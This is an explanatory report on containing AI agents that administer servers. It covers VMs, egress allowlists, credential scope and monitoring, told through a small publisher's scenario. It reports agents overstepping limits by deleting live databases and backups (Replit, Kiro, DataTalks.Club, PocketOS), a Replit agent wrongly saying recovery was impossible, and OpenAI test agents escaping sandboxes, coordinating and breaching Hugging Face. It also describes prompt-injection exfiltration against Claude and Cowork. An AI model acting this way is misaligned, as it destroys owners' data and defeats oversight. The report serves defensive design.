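Anthropic saves capacity by stopping idle VMs. According to its *Set up and manage the new unified Claude experience*, each chat that needs to run code gets its own VM, which Anthropic stops after a few minutes of inactivity. It saves the disk as an encrypted snapshot, and the environment expires 30 days after its creation. Anthropic set 1 December 2026 as the date for this to become the default for existing Team customers, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Merges Claude Chat and Cowork for Enterprise Users* (2026) gives 16 November for Enterprise customers. The method suits office work with long pauses,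 but the publisher's website has to answer a reader at 4 a.m., so its machine can't stop in the same way.

Each separate machine also needs its own maintenance. A shared server has one kernel to update, while 100 VMs have 100 guest kernels as well as those on the hosts. If each VM independently has a 1% chance of missing an urgent update, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 misses it. The company has to find any VM that missed the update, although an unpatched VM mainly endangers one tenant rather than everyone, as an unpatched shared kernel would.

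NVIDIA allows only approved images and refreshes them periodically, so staff can fix the image once instead of repairing each VM by hand. This works because employees can't build their own VMs. A spare computer under a desk is the hardest to keep up to date, because people may forget it exists until it stops working. The publisher would have to put its updates on someone's calendar, or let the agent install them and have a person check that it did.

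The least obvious drawback of a boundary is that it can also block the people who are supposed to monitor the agent. Many companies install endpoint detection software, which checks the programs and files on each computer for signs of an attack. When companies assessed Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor what Claude was doing. The software ran on the laptop and could detect the VM only as a single closed process. According to Anthropic's help pages, such software also can't monitor Claude in the cloud version, which runs on servers where the customer's software isn't installed.

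Anthropic lets administrators export a record of prompts, replies, tool use and errors instead, and Enterprise customers can retrieve session transcripts. In June 2026, the company's help page said that Cowork activity was missing from its audit logs and its compliance data service. By October, the compliance service included it. But Anthropic concedes that a log administrators collect afterwards does not replace live monitoring. The records describe what the agent asked its tools to do, so they may show little of what a program did after the agent started it.

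NVIDIA avoids much of this problem by putting the detection software inside each employee's VM, which it can do because its own staff manage the image. An agent with root access could switch that software off, so NVIDIA also collects events from outside the VM. Outside monitoring can show that a VM has begun sending large amounts of data to a new address, but usually not which program is responsible. If the publisher's agent has administrator rights, the publisher needs monitoring both inside and outside the VM, and it should send the logs to a system where the agent can't edit them.

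## What a dedicated machine does not protect

Suppose the publisher's agent has a VM to itself and the hypervisor never fails. The publisher asks the agent to tell customers about a delayed book. The agent misreads the order table, emails all 6,000 people on the mailing list with the buyers' addresses attached, and refunds 300 orders that had already shipped. It used the email and payment services as the publisher allowed, and rebuilding the VM won't recall the emails.

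The agent could do this because its job requires ways to affect people outside the machine. It holds credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a service that it may act for its owner) and connects to other companies' systems. It also reads what outsiders write, such as customers' emails, which may contain hidden instructions. Without this access, the agent would be almost harmless to anyone else, but it couldn't renew a certificate or answer a customer.

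### What a credential or a connection allows

A credential's scope is which actions it permits, which data it covers, and how long it lasts. One password for the order database might let the agent read last week's orders until midnight, while another might let it delete any order at any time, and the two could look identical in a settings file. Anthropic says an owner can deploy an agent far more widely if it has read-only access to a database than if it can write to the live system.

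Owners also hand over credentials without meaning to. Anthropic warns that even a read-only copy of a code folder can expose database passwords and cloud keys, because developers often leave them in settings files. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which presents a security design for agents in healthcare, describes an audit that found keys in start-up scripts, project folders and files that any account on the machine could read.

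An egress allowlist is a list of the outside addresses that the agent's environment may contact, with all others blocked. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* puts egress limits among three mandatory controls for coding agents, along with two limits on which files the agent may change. It recommends a separate kernel but does not require one. This ranking makes sense for hidden instructions, the threat NVIDIA had in mind, because an attacker who can't get data out of the machine gains much less from controlling the agent.

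Anthropic now thinks of each entry on its allowlist as "a capability grant", though it used to think of the list as a filter on destinations. Allowing a domain (the name that identifies a website or online service) allows every function that the agent can reach through it. If the publisher allows its payment company's domain so that the agent can check whether a customer has paid, the agent may also be able to issue refunds, export the customer list, and change the bank account that receives the money. A proxy that checks only the address can't tell these requests apart, so the publisher has to rely on the credential's scope or on a proxy that inspects the request.

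The list can also become more permissive without anyone editing it. An owner can keep a locally installed tool at one version, but Anthropic points out that a remote tool can change its behaviour after the owner has approved it. An address that the publisher approved in January may offer new functions by October.

### Two cases at Anthropic

In the internal exercise of February 2026, the Anthropic employee received the malicious prompt in an email that looked like an ordinary request for help. The prompt read like routine instructions except for one step, which sent out the employee's cloud credentials. Claude carried out that step in 24 of 25 runs.

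This figure describes one well-made prompt, so it isn't a general success rate for such attacks. Anthropic's explanation applies more widely. Its models' safeguards check for actions that depart from what the user wants, but here the user had supplied the instruction. The company thinks a human contractor would have followed the same script, and concludes that only limits on file access and outbound traffic would have stopped the attack. A dedicated VM would have helped if the employee's credentials had been kept elsewhere, but the attack would have taken them just as quickly from inside a VM with an open connection.

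After the exercise, researchers shared the prompt on Anthropic's internal Slack, where someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The team added a marker to the discussion so that it would notice if an agent picked up the prompt. Even if each agent had been running on its own machine, they could all have received the same instruction through Slack.

The flaw in Claude Cowork became public on 14 January 2026, according to Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* by PromptArmor, a company that sells monitoring of AI products. Its testers connected Cowork to a folder of confidential property documents and gave it a file containing a hidden instruction. Claude then sent a loan estimate to an outsider's account without anyone having to approve the transfer. The main demonstration used Claude Haiku, but a separate test also succeeded against Opus 4.5, which was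 better at resisting such instructions.

Cowork's VM worked as intended. It blocked most of the internet but allowed access to Anthropic's own service, which the product needs to function. That service also stores files for other customers, so the VM could send files to their accounts. Anthropic fixed the flaw with a proxy that accepts only requests from the VM's own session.

Anthropic put this proxy inside the VM because its servers can't tell Cowork's requests from any other customer's. The same placement would work poorly on the publisher's server, because the agent has root there and could switch the proxy off. A proxy on the host could do the same check if it handled only that VM's traffic.

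PromptArmor also says that the researcher Johann Rehberger had reported the weakness in claude.ai before Cowork existed, and that Anthropic acknowledged it without fixing it. If so, Anthropic released Cowork with a known egress problem, even though the new product could reach many more of its users' files. The publisher could make the same mistake by copying an allowlist from a test machine to the live server, where the same entry exposes the order database.

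Logs may not reveal this kind of loss. Anthropic warns that when a hidden instruction makes an agent send data through a permitted service, the log shows a successful, authorised request. The publisher would need to know what normal traffic looks like to notice the problem.

### Services that separate machines share

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses. Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access and was meant to work alone. But agents often need to install software, so the sandboxes could reach an internal service that supplied packages. Agents used that service to communicate with one another, reach the internet, and break into part of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

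METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Two staff members from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, worked on the investigation at OpenAI for six days with a colleague from Redwood Research. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, though they admit these agents were often unreliable. They didn't check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

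According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained private data and credentials. OpenAI adds in its technical report that the agents downloaded four private code repositories and used accounts or applications belonging to customers of two other companies. They later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data, but stopped work on the model mainly responsible and delayed other training.

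Hugging Face had no part in the test but bore much of the burden. It had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets, but advises users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. When the company published this on 16 July, it didn't know which model had attacked it. OpenAI made the connection four days later.

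Unlike in the Cowork case, some boundaries failed in this incident. The agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package service, and some also gained control of the VM around their sandbox. OpenAI had instructed them to attack software and had left out safeguards that it uses in its products. In a later test, product settings reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The incident is therefore weak evidence of how often an agent with an ordinary job would do anything similar.

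The incident is much better evidence about network design. OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access is insufficient when a sandbox can reach another system that can connect to the internet. METR notes that the package service wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. Each sandbox held only one agent, but the package service had thousands of users, many with the same credential. Heavy activity by agents had already taken the service down on 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face began.

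Separate machines can therefore depend on the same services in ways that are easy to miss. Suppose the publisher and the law firm each rent a dedicated host from the same hosting company. Both install updates from the company's package store, keep backups in its storage, and send logs to its monitoring system. They share no processor, disk or kernel. But if the publisher's agent can alter a package in the store, the law firm may install the altered package that night. If the agent fills the backup storage, the firm's backup may fail.

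The publisher can look for hidden tenants by listing every service its machine contacts. For each service, the publisher should find out who else uses it, what the agent can write there, who will read what the agent writes, and what the service can contact. A package store that the agent can only read is much safer than one it can change, though a read-only store could still deliver a bad package to everyone who uses it.

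OpenAI has since removed the package service from these research sandboxes and required microVMs for the work. It has also put network limits at two independent layers, partly to stop a compromised sandbox from changing its own limits (see the next section).

### What narrower access costs

The publisher can reduce most of its agent's permissions and still let it do at least some of the job. The limits below are examples. Some services don't offer controls this fine, in which case a proxy outside the machine may be able to check each request.

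| Service | Broad access | Narrower access | What the publisher gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Order database | Read, change and delete everything | Read orders and change their delivery status | The agent can't repair a damaged record |
| Payments | The whole account | Look up payments and refund up to $30 | Larger refunds wait for a person |
| Email | Send to anyone | Send to one customer at a time, up to 20 an hour | A person has to send announcements |
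| Domain settings | Change anything | Add only the record that renews the certificate | A person has to move the site to a new server |
| Backups | Read, write and delete | Add new backups | Something else has to delete old ones |

These limits would have slowed the mass email to 20 messages an hour, so someone could have stopped it long before it reached all 6,000 people. They might not have stopped the refunds, because 300 refunds could each be below $30, so the publisher would also need a daily limit on total refunds.

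Keeping credentials outside the machine addresses a different problem. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) explains that an agent holding a key can both use it and reveal it. If a proxy adds the key to requests instead, as in Anthropic's strict container, the agent can use the key only where the proxy allows.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested a product of this kind made by their employer, Corvic. Code in the sandbox made a request to the code-hosting site GitHub without ever holding the key. The key didn't appear in any of the files, settings or outside services that the researchers checked, and all 16 checks gave the expected result. This was a small test by the vendor, and it didn't include an attempt to hijack an agent.

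Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, with a maximum of 25. The scores are their judgements rather than measurements. They thought their product reduced the score for a user pasting a key into a prompt from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with excessive permissions only from 20 to 15. This difference matters to the publisher because an AI operator whose key allows it to delete orders can still delete them when a proxy holds the key.

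One of the two services in the test didn't work because the product put the key in the wrong part of the request. No secret leaked, but an agent that depended on the service would have been stuck. A proxy also has to decrypt most web traffic before it can add a key, so the owner has to make the agent's machine trust the proxy's certificate. Some programs ignore proxy settings by default. Anthropic suggests custom tools as an alternative. These run outside the boundary and avoid the decryption, but the agent can then do only what someone has built a tool for.

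According to *Airlock* (2026), even a well-hidden key can get back to the agent if the service that receives it accidentally includes it in a response. A credential that expires in an hour is much less useful to a thief than one that lasts a year. Short lifetimes do less to stop an attacker who still controls the agent, because the agent can keep requesting new credentials. They can also cause jobs to fail when the system that issues credentials is down.

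Permissions can change with the task as well as with time. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) proposes working out an agent's permissions from the text of each task when someone assigns it. It argues mainly that an agent, however capable, can't misuse a credential that nobody issued. This would work well for the publisher's sales analysis, which has a clear beginning and end. Permissions are harder to set for "Keep the website running", because the instruction doesn't show what the agent will need during an outage.

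Owners who set strict permissions should expect agents to complete fewer tasks at a higher cost per task. *Permission Denied* (2026) compared agents on 89 tasks with and without a hardened policy based on guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. All twelve combinations of a model and its controlling program completed fewer tasks under the policy, with losses of 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points. Grok 4.5 had the smallest loss, but its cost per task rose by 167%, while Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest loss and a 21% rise in cost. Part of the loss was intended, because some tasks were impossible under the policy by design and still counted as failures.

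Making permissions conditional can preserve some of the usefulness that restrictions remove. *SkillScope* (2026) examined agents' skills and found that simply removing excessive actions substantially damaged legitimate work. Its method instead leaves an action available when the current task requires it. With this method, the number of skills that triggered excessive actions fell from 95 to 13, and those 13 still need another control.

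Separate accounts make it easier to see which agent did something and to cut that agent off. Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one credential for the package service, so cancelling it would have affected all of them. The publisher should give its agent a separate account with each service. Kenney and colleagues also recommend separate identities for reading and writing. Somebody has to create these accounts, perhaps pay for them, and remember to close them.

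Limited egress is most disruptive when the agent needs something new. If a plug-in's maker moves its downloads to another address, the agent can't install the update until someone changes the list. NVIDIA recommends asking a person about every exception, and says that approving a connection once and allowing it from then on is inadequate. That is a heavy demand on people who already approve requests without reading them, and on an unattended server there may be nobody to ask. The publisher could avoid most of these interruptions, without creating another shared service, by keeping a private copy of the packages that is read-only for its agent.

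An agent with too little access may also start looking for another route. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. OpenAI now rewards its models for asking for clarification or stopping when a task is impossible. When the publisher removes a permission, it should tell the agent what to do instead, even if only to leave a message and wait until morning.

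### Whether isolation is still worth paying for

These cases invite the objection that isolation is pointless. Cowork's VM held, but files were still exfiltrated, and in the February exercise credentials were exfiltrated without any attack on a boundary. An attacker can more easily use a permitted service than attack the hypervisor, so money spent on the hypervisor seems wasted.

The objection is a sound argument against paying for a dedicated host when the owner already has a good VM, but not against having a boundary at all, because the other controls depend on one. An egress allowlist works only if the agent has no other route to the network, and a proxy can keep secrets from the agent only if the agent can't read the proxy's files. On the publisher's everyday laptop, an agent given a limited payment credential might find the full credential in the browser.

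Isolation also limits which data can leak. In the February exercise, the credentials were in a file on the employee's computer. A VM that held only the project would not have contained them. Cowork could send out files from the folder its user had connected, but not from the rest of the laptop.

In the OpenAI incident, an agent took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company. Modal confirmed that its platform and the isolation between customers had held, so its other customers were safe from that agent. But this isolation did not stop the customer's container from contacting the internet, and the agents used the container to reach Hugging Face.

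## When the agent can alter its own infrastructure

An owner wants an AI operator to change the machine it runs on by installing updates, editing settings and scheduling jobs. If it also has a login for the hosting company, it can enlarge the machine, rent another one, or delete both. Many of the limits an owner sets are settings too, so the owner can rely on them only if the agent can't edit them.

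### Three things an agent might change

The inside of a machine is everything an administrator can alter after logging in. The machine's definition is the control plane's record of its size, what may connect to it, who has rights over it, and whether it exists. The means of recovery and accountability are backups, logs, and the owner's ability to stop the agent.

| | Inside of the machine | Definition of the machine | Recovery and accountability |
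| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Examples | Packages, settings, scheduled jobs | Size, network rules, permissions, spending, deletion | Backups, records, the off switch |
| Work that needs the right | Installing the web server, renewing the certificate | Enlarging a disk before it fills up, adding a server in launch week | Testing a restore, removing expired backups |
| What can go wrong by accident | An update breaks the shop, or a clean-up job deletes authors' uploads | The agent opens the database to the whole internet, or deletes the live server instead of the test one | The agent deletes backups to free space, or turns off a backup job that slows the site |
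| What a rebuild undoes | Nearly everything on the system disk | Nothing, because the rebuild follows the definition | The backup program's settings |
| What a rebuild can't undo | Lost orders that no backup holds, emails already sent | Money spent, data that strangers copied, deleted disks | Missing backups and logs |

A rebuild replaces the system disk with a clean image and restores the data. It removes a bad package or a forgotten scheduled job, unless the mistake is in the image or the data. Suppose the publisher's agent also maintains the script that sets up new machines, and it adds a line that makes every uploaded file public. Each weekly rebuild will make the files public again. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw, since fixed, that let a misled agent save unsafe settings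 that stayed in effect after a restart.

Some changes that appear local to the agent's machine are stored elsewhere. Microsoft warns that an attacker who controls an agent may leave behind new permissions that let outside applications use the agent's accounts. An agent can do the same innocently, for example by connecting a scheduling tool to the publisher's calendar for one festival and never disconnecting it. The calendar service stores that permission, so reinstalling the agent's machine doesn't remove it.

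An agent can easily disable its own off switch by accident. One that looks after a website should come back after a reboot, so it may well register itself as a system service, as it did with the site. If the publisher sees something alarming and stops the agent's program, the operating system restarts it a few seconds later. The publisher then can't stop the agent from inside the machine, even though the agent never tried to resist.

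Podala Narasimha wants owners to have a single, rehearsed action that cancels the agent's credentials, shuts down its program, cuts off its network and ends its open sessions. In his design, every action passes through a gateway, so cancelling the credentials stops the agent even if its program keeps running. Cancelling them wouldn't be enough for the publisher, because its agent can change its own VM without going through any outside service. The publisher would also have to switch the VM off from the hosting company's control panel, and should then check for work the agent has left with other companies, such as a newsletter scheduled for the next morning.

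### Keeping the controls out of reach

An agent with administrator rights in a VM can remove any control that depends on the VM's own kernel, and it can do so without any bad motive. Suppose a new payment plug-in can't connect, and the agent switches off the VM's firewall to find out why. The plug-in starts working, the agent reports success, and the firewall stays off. If the hosting company had enforced the same firewall rules outside the VM, the plug-in would still have failed, and the agent would have had to ask someone to change them.

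Administrator rights are therefore tolerable only if the machine's definition and the means of recovery are kept outside the machine. If the agent can't touch the nightly backups, the publisher can lose at most a day of orders from the machine, and it could reconstruct many of those from the payment company's records. If an agent with the same rights inside the VM can also delete the backups, the publisher can lose every order it has taken.

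As described earlier, only two of the six main isolation mechanisms Anthropic used for Claude Cowork's VM would still work if the agent had full rights inside the VM. The other four were useful in the original design because Claude ran as an ordinary Linux user and couldn't simply switch them off. The publisher's agent is an administrator, so the publisher should treat any similar controls inside its VM as protection only against accidental mistakes.

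The publisher can sort its own controls in the same way:

- A firewall inside the VM depends on the agent leaving it alone, while a network rule at the hosting company does not.
- A log file on the VM is open to editing, but the agent can't alter copies it has already sent to a system where it can only add entries.
- A backup program on the VM may quietly stop running. The hosting company can copy the whole disk on its own schedule, whatever happens inside.

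An outer limit, such as a VM, can't undo damage done inside it. If Claude ruins a spreadsheet in a folder the user has connected to Cowork, the VM can't restore the earlier version, so the user needs a backup somewhere else.

An owner can also undo the separation with one password. If the publisher saves its main login for the hosting company on the VM so that the agent can enlarge the disk, the agent can also reach the machine's definition and perhaps the backups. Even a hypervisor that works perfectly doesn't block requests that the agent sends to the control plane with a valid login.

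Podala Narasimha applies this to permissions. Agents in a Kubernetes cluster have an identity there, and a record called a binding connects that identity to rights in the company's cloud account. He says the platform team, which runs the cluster for everyone else, should own these bindings. Otherwise an agent with write access to its own part of the cluster might be able to widen its cloud permissions by editing its settings. He also has the cluster's control plane reject any agent's attempt to change workloads in the areas that hold the control plane's own services or the agents themselves. This check applies even if an agent gets around the gateway.

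His limits become stricter as the possible harm grows. Agents may read in any environment and make ordinary changes in development without approval, but they need a person's approval to change a live system. Deletion needs approval even in development, and the control plane blocks it entirely on live systems.

A small publisher with no platform team can get most of the benefit by keeping permissions and backups in a second hosting account that only the owner can log in to. The owner then has to do some jobs personally, such as approving a larger server, and should make sure at least one colleague can do them too.

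*Airlock* applies the same principle by putting the policy checks and the audit log in a separate VM from the agent's. This separation made test tasks take 7% longer on average, and the machine's own share of the work took 33% longer.

### Four deletions

In each of the following cases, an agent used access it already had to destroy or take down something its owner needed. No agent broke through a hypervisor. These cases became news because they were dramatic, so we can't use them to estimate how often agents make such mistakes.

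In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a service where people build software by instructing an agent, deleted data from a user's live database. The user, SaaStr.AI founder Jason Lemkin, was 	trying out the service in a 12-day experiment. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him that he couldn't roll the database back, but he recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, improve its rollback system, and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. NDTV reports that he also promised an investigation and said Replit could restore a project from a backup with one click.

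Separating the databases is the most useful of these changes because it works whatever the agent does in development, whereas a planning mode helps only while someone has it switched on.

In December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's programming agent, make changes to a system that customers use. The Decoder, summarising reporting by the *Financial Times*, says Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper's sources were four unnamed people familiar with the matter. Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026) adds that Kiro normally needs approval from two people, but had inherited broader permissions from the person using it.

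Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and denied that AI was the cause. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* quotes the company as calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence". Amazon said the interruption was brief and affected one service, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions. It also denied a report of a second incident. The company now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems.

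Kiro's permissions made the deletion possible, and Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same system. But if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent also chose a drastic method for a job that engineers had trusted it with. Either way, Amazon could have prevented the outage by giving Kiro narrower permissions than those of the engineer who started the agent.

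Amazon made a similar argument after several outages on its shopping site and app in early 2026. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference was gone by the time staff met to discuss the incidents. Amazon said that only one of them involved AI, and that its systems had let a user's error do more damage than it should have.

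**DataTalks.Club, February 2026.** The coder in Nolan's headline is Alexey Grigorev, who runs online courses. He described the night in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, writing as alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code and Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources and keeps a file listing everything it manages. That file was still on his old computer, so Terraform found no record of his existing servers and began to create duplicates.

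Grigorev stopped it and told Claude to delete only the duplicates. He also copied the old list to the new computer so that Claude could compare the two sets. Claude put the old list into use without Grigorev noticing. Claude then proposed deleting everything on the list through Terraform, because this would be "cleaner and simpler" than removing items one by one. This sounded logical to Grigorev, and he let it go ahead. But the list now described the live course platform, so Terraform deleted the platform's servers, network and database, which held two and a half years of students' work. The automated backups disappeared with the database.

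Grigorev took the blame and said he had relied too much on the agent. Anthropic hadn't responded to *Fortune*'s request for comment when Nolan's article appeared. The agent was using a wrong description of what infrastructure existed, and one command based on that description caused the deletions. A person could have made the same mistake, but might have read the list first.

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, and the backups stored with it. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, was using Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working on an unrelated problem and had found a token for the hosting company, Railway, on the user's computer. Nobody had told it to delete a database, but it treated deletion as a step towards the solution. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database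 in nine seconds*, the agent deleted both with a single request, causing a 30-hour outage.

TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane emphasized the surrounding systems more than the model. Railway let a single request delete a volume (a virtual disk rented separately from a server) and its backups without confirmation. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers already had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's control panel, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. Railway has now extended the 48-hour delay to programs and to the backups. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) found no similar statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

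The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offers tokens for a single workspace, project or environment, and admits that its website didn't make the right choice obvious. A narrower token limits where an agent can act, but it may still let the agent delete whatever is there. If the publisher's agent looks after only the project that contains the live database, limiting the token to that project won't protect the database.

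### What brought the data back

The companies and customers recovered most or all of the lost data in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, although at first it seemed unrecoverable. Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, Grigorev could see no backups in his AWS account, and PocketOS's backups looked unavailable in Railway's control panel.

An owner in this position should stop the agent and call the hosting company before accepting that the data is gone. Asking the agent isn't enough, because it may not know what the company keeps and may invent an answer. Further repairs can make recovery harder. Abdelwahab observes that a person who notices a mistake will usually stop and ask for help, while an agent tends to continue and sometimes makes things worse.

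AWS found a copy of Grigorev's database that he couldn't see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows. Railway says it keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. In both cases, the provider apparently had a copy that the customer's credentials couldn't delete.

An owner shouldn't count on this luck. Grigorev had to upgrade his support contract at midnight to get a quick answer, which added about 10% to his cloud bill, and he spent part of the next day preparing for a permanent loss. The publisher can get the same protection in advance by keeping a copy in an account whose password the agent never has.

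Grigorev's new arrangements are a good model, with some gaps. He now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, software spends 20 to 30 minutes creating a new database from the latest automated backup, then runs a simple query to check that it works. This gives him a recent copy that he knows he can use. The query would catch an empty or damaged backup, but it wouldn't reveal that last month's orders are missing.

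Grigorev also turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, though he notes that anyone with the right access can switch it off with a command. The protection prevents most accidents, but an agent trying to complete a deletion may treat it as an error to fix. It can stop such an agent only if the agent lacks permission to remove it. Grigorev also stopped letting agents run commands at all, and he now reads each Terraform plan and carries it out himself. That suits someone who changes the servers a few times a month, but not the publisher, which wants its site repaired even at 3 a.m.

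Railway's delay protects a volume from deletion, but an agent with a database password can still empty every table and leave the volume in place. Abdelwahab writes that the problem "can’t happen moving forward", which is true of a request to delete the volume. If an agent emptied the tables instead, the publisher would still need earlier backups to recover the data.

### Repairs that make things worse

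An agent can cause an outage without deleting anything. Podala Narasimha describes an agent that keeps restarting a program whose failures come from a database it depends on. Each restart interrupts the customers who were still getting through, and the program fails again because the database hasn't changed. Every restart is permitted and looks reasonable on its own.

If the agent can change the machine's definition, the loop can also cost money. Suppose one inefficient database query slows down the publisher's website on the night before a big launch. The agent decides that the site needs more capacity and adds a server every ten minutes from midnight until 8 a.m. At an assumed $70 a month each, the 48 new servers will cost $3,360 a month until somebody removes them. They also make the site slower, because they all send requests to the same slow database.

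Podala Narasimha proposes giving each agent a budget that limits its spending and the number of changes it may make in a given time. He also proposes a circuit breaker that hands the problem from the agent to a person after several failed repairs of the same thing, repeated policy refusals, or a change that doesn't improve the measurement that prompted it. The last condition would have stopped the publisher's agent after one or two servers, because the pages were still slow.

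The budget has to be kept outside the agent's machine, since an agent in a repair loop might otherwise raise its own limit as part of the repair. The owner also has to choose the limit carefully. A limit of three servers would have kept the extra cost to $210 a month instead of $3,360, but it could leave the site short of capacity on the one day when it needs five.

### An agent told to cut the hosting bill

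Suppose the publisher pays $255 a month for hosting and tells its agent to reduce the bill. Three of its storage volumes aren't attached to any server. One is a test copy left over from the move to the new server, another is the old server's disk, and the third holds the only print-ready files of 150 older books, which a designer uses twice a year for reprints.

| | Now | Agent can delete volumes and backups | Agent can only propose deletions |
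| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web server, mostly idle | $120 | $60 after switching to a smaller one | $60 after switching to a smaller one |
| Live disk | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Test copy | $30 | $0 | $0 once the owner agrees |
| Old server's disk | $20 | $0 | $0 once the owner agrees |
| Print files | $40 | $0 | $40, because the owner keeps them |
| Backups | $25 for 30 days | $10 for 7 days | $25 for 30 days |
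| Total per month | $255 | $90 | $145 |

The agent with more rights saves an extra $55 a month, and its report will look better, but it has also deleted print files that would cost $30,000 to remake, at $200 a book. That sum would have paid for the storage volume that held them for more than 62 years. Nothing in the hosting account distinguished that volume from the other unattached ones, so the agent's guess was sensible given what it could see. The designer would discover the loss at the next reprint.

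Backups are also at risk, because they add to the bill every month and in a normal month nobody uses them. An agent looking for unused things to remove will find them, so an owner who asks it to cut costs should explicitly exclude the backups and also deny it permission to delete them.

The agent that can only propose deletions does half an hour of useful research. It lists each volume's size, cost and date of last use, and the owner makes three decisions. An approval should cover only the volume the owner has seen. Podala Narasimha ties each approval to one exact request and gives it an expiry date, so an agent couldn't use permission to delete the test copy to delete the print files next month.

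Instead of requiring human review, the publisher could delay deletions. Keeping all three volumes for another 48 hours, as Railway does, would cost about $6. That would protect a live database very well, since somebody notices its loss within minutes, but it would not help with files that the designer needs twice a year. A six-month delay would cover those files, but keeping all three volumes that long would cost $540. If the hosting company offers archive storage at a fifth of the price, the publisher could instead move the files there and save $32 a month without losing anything.

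Both versions of the agent switched to a smaller web server, which may be too small in launch week. The publisher can reverse that change in minutes, so it's reasonable to let the agent make it alone. Denying the agent the right to delete volumes doesn't protect the live disk, because the disk is attached to the agent's machine and an administrator there can erase everything on it. Recovering the contents would then depend on the backups.

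People make this kind of saving too. Grigorev put his new website in the same setup as the course platform to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, although Claude had advised him to keep them separate.

### Risks that remain

Even if the publisher keeps the machine's definition and backups out of the agent's reach, a mistake inside the machine can go unnoticed until every good backup is gone. Suppose the agent schedules a job that deletes customer accounts with no orders in the past year, including those of authors, who never order anything. If an author complains after 45 days and the publisher keeps backups for only 30 days, every remaining copy is missing those accounts. Keeping one backup a month for a year would solve this cheaply. The publisher could also have a person compare the machine's scheduled jobs and network rules with a written list every month or so.

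Some bad changes will pass every check. Podala Narasimha concedes that a policy can forbid actions known to be harmful but can't be used to judge whether a permitted one is wise. An agent can also propose a change that contains a subtle mistake, and catching it depends on how carefully someone reads the change. Reviewers are likely to catch a request to delete the live database but may well miss a new setting that cuts the time customers have to complete a payment from ten minutes to one.

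Costs can rise slowly without any loop. An agent might add a little disk space every week, or a second server for safety, and stay within its budget each time. An owner who checks the total only once a year could end up paying for a lot of unused capacity. The outer controls, including a separate account, longer backup retention and a nightly restore test, also add to the bill.

The outer layer can have flaws too. Podala Narasimha points out that the owner also has to trust the isolation software and the programs that enforce policy. His design also spreads its rules over many tools, and someone has to test that they agree. Railway's rules didn't agree, because they set a sensible delay for people who used its control panel but none for programs, and an agent normally works like a program. The publisher can test its own provider for this kind of gap by creating an empty volume and trying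 to delete it with the agent's credentials, through every route the provider offers.

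## Who sets the containment level and who answers for a failure

Four companies had a part in the loss of PocketOS's database: Anthropic as the model's developer, Cursor as the maker of the agent, Railway as the host, and PocketOS itself. Each might have prevented the deletion or made it less serious, but PocketOS and the car rental companies that use its software suffered the outage.

### What each party can see and control

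An agent's containment level results from decisions that several parties make separately, often by leaving a default setting alone. For the publisher's agent on a shared host, the positions are roughly these:

| Party | Can see | Can control | Can lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | How the model behaves in tests, and some records of its use | The model's tendencies, and whether to release it | Customers and reputation |
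| Cloud provider | Traffic and load, from outside the machine | The hypervisor, the control plane and their default settings | The trust of many customers at once |
| Deploying organisation (the publisher) | The agent's instructions, accounts and logs | Passwords, network rules, backups, and which boundary to pay for | Its own data, and its customers' |
| Individual user (the web editor) | Her own requests and the agent's replies | What she asks for, approves and connects | Her files, and perhaps her job |
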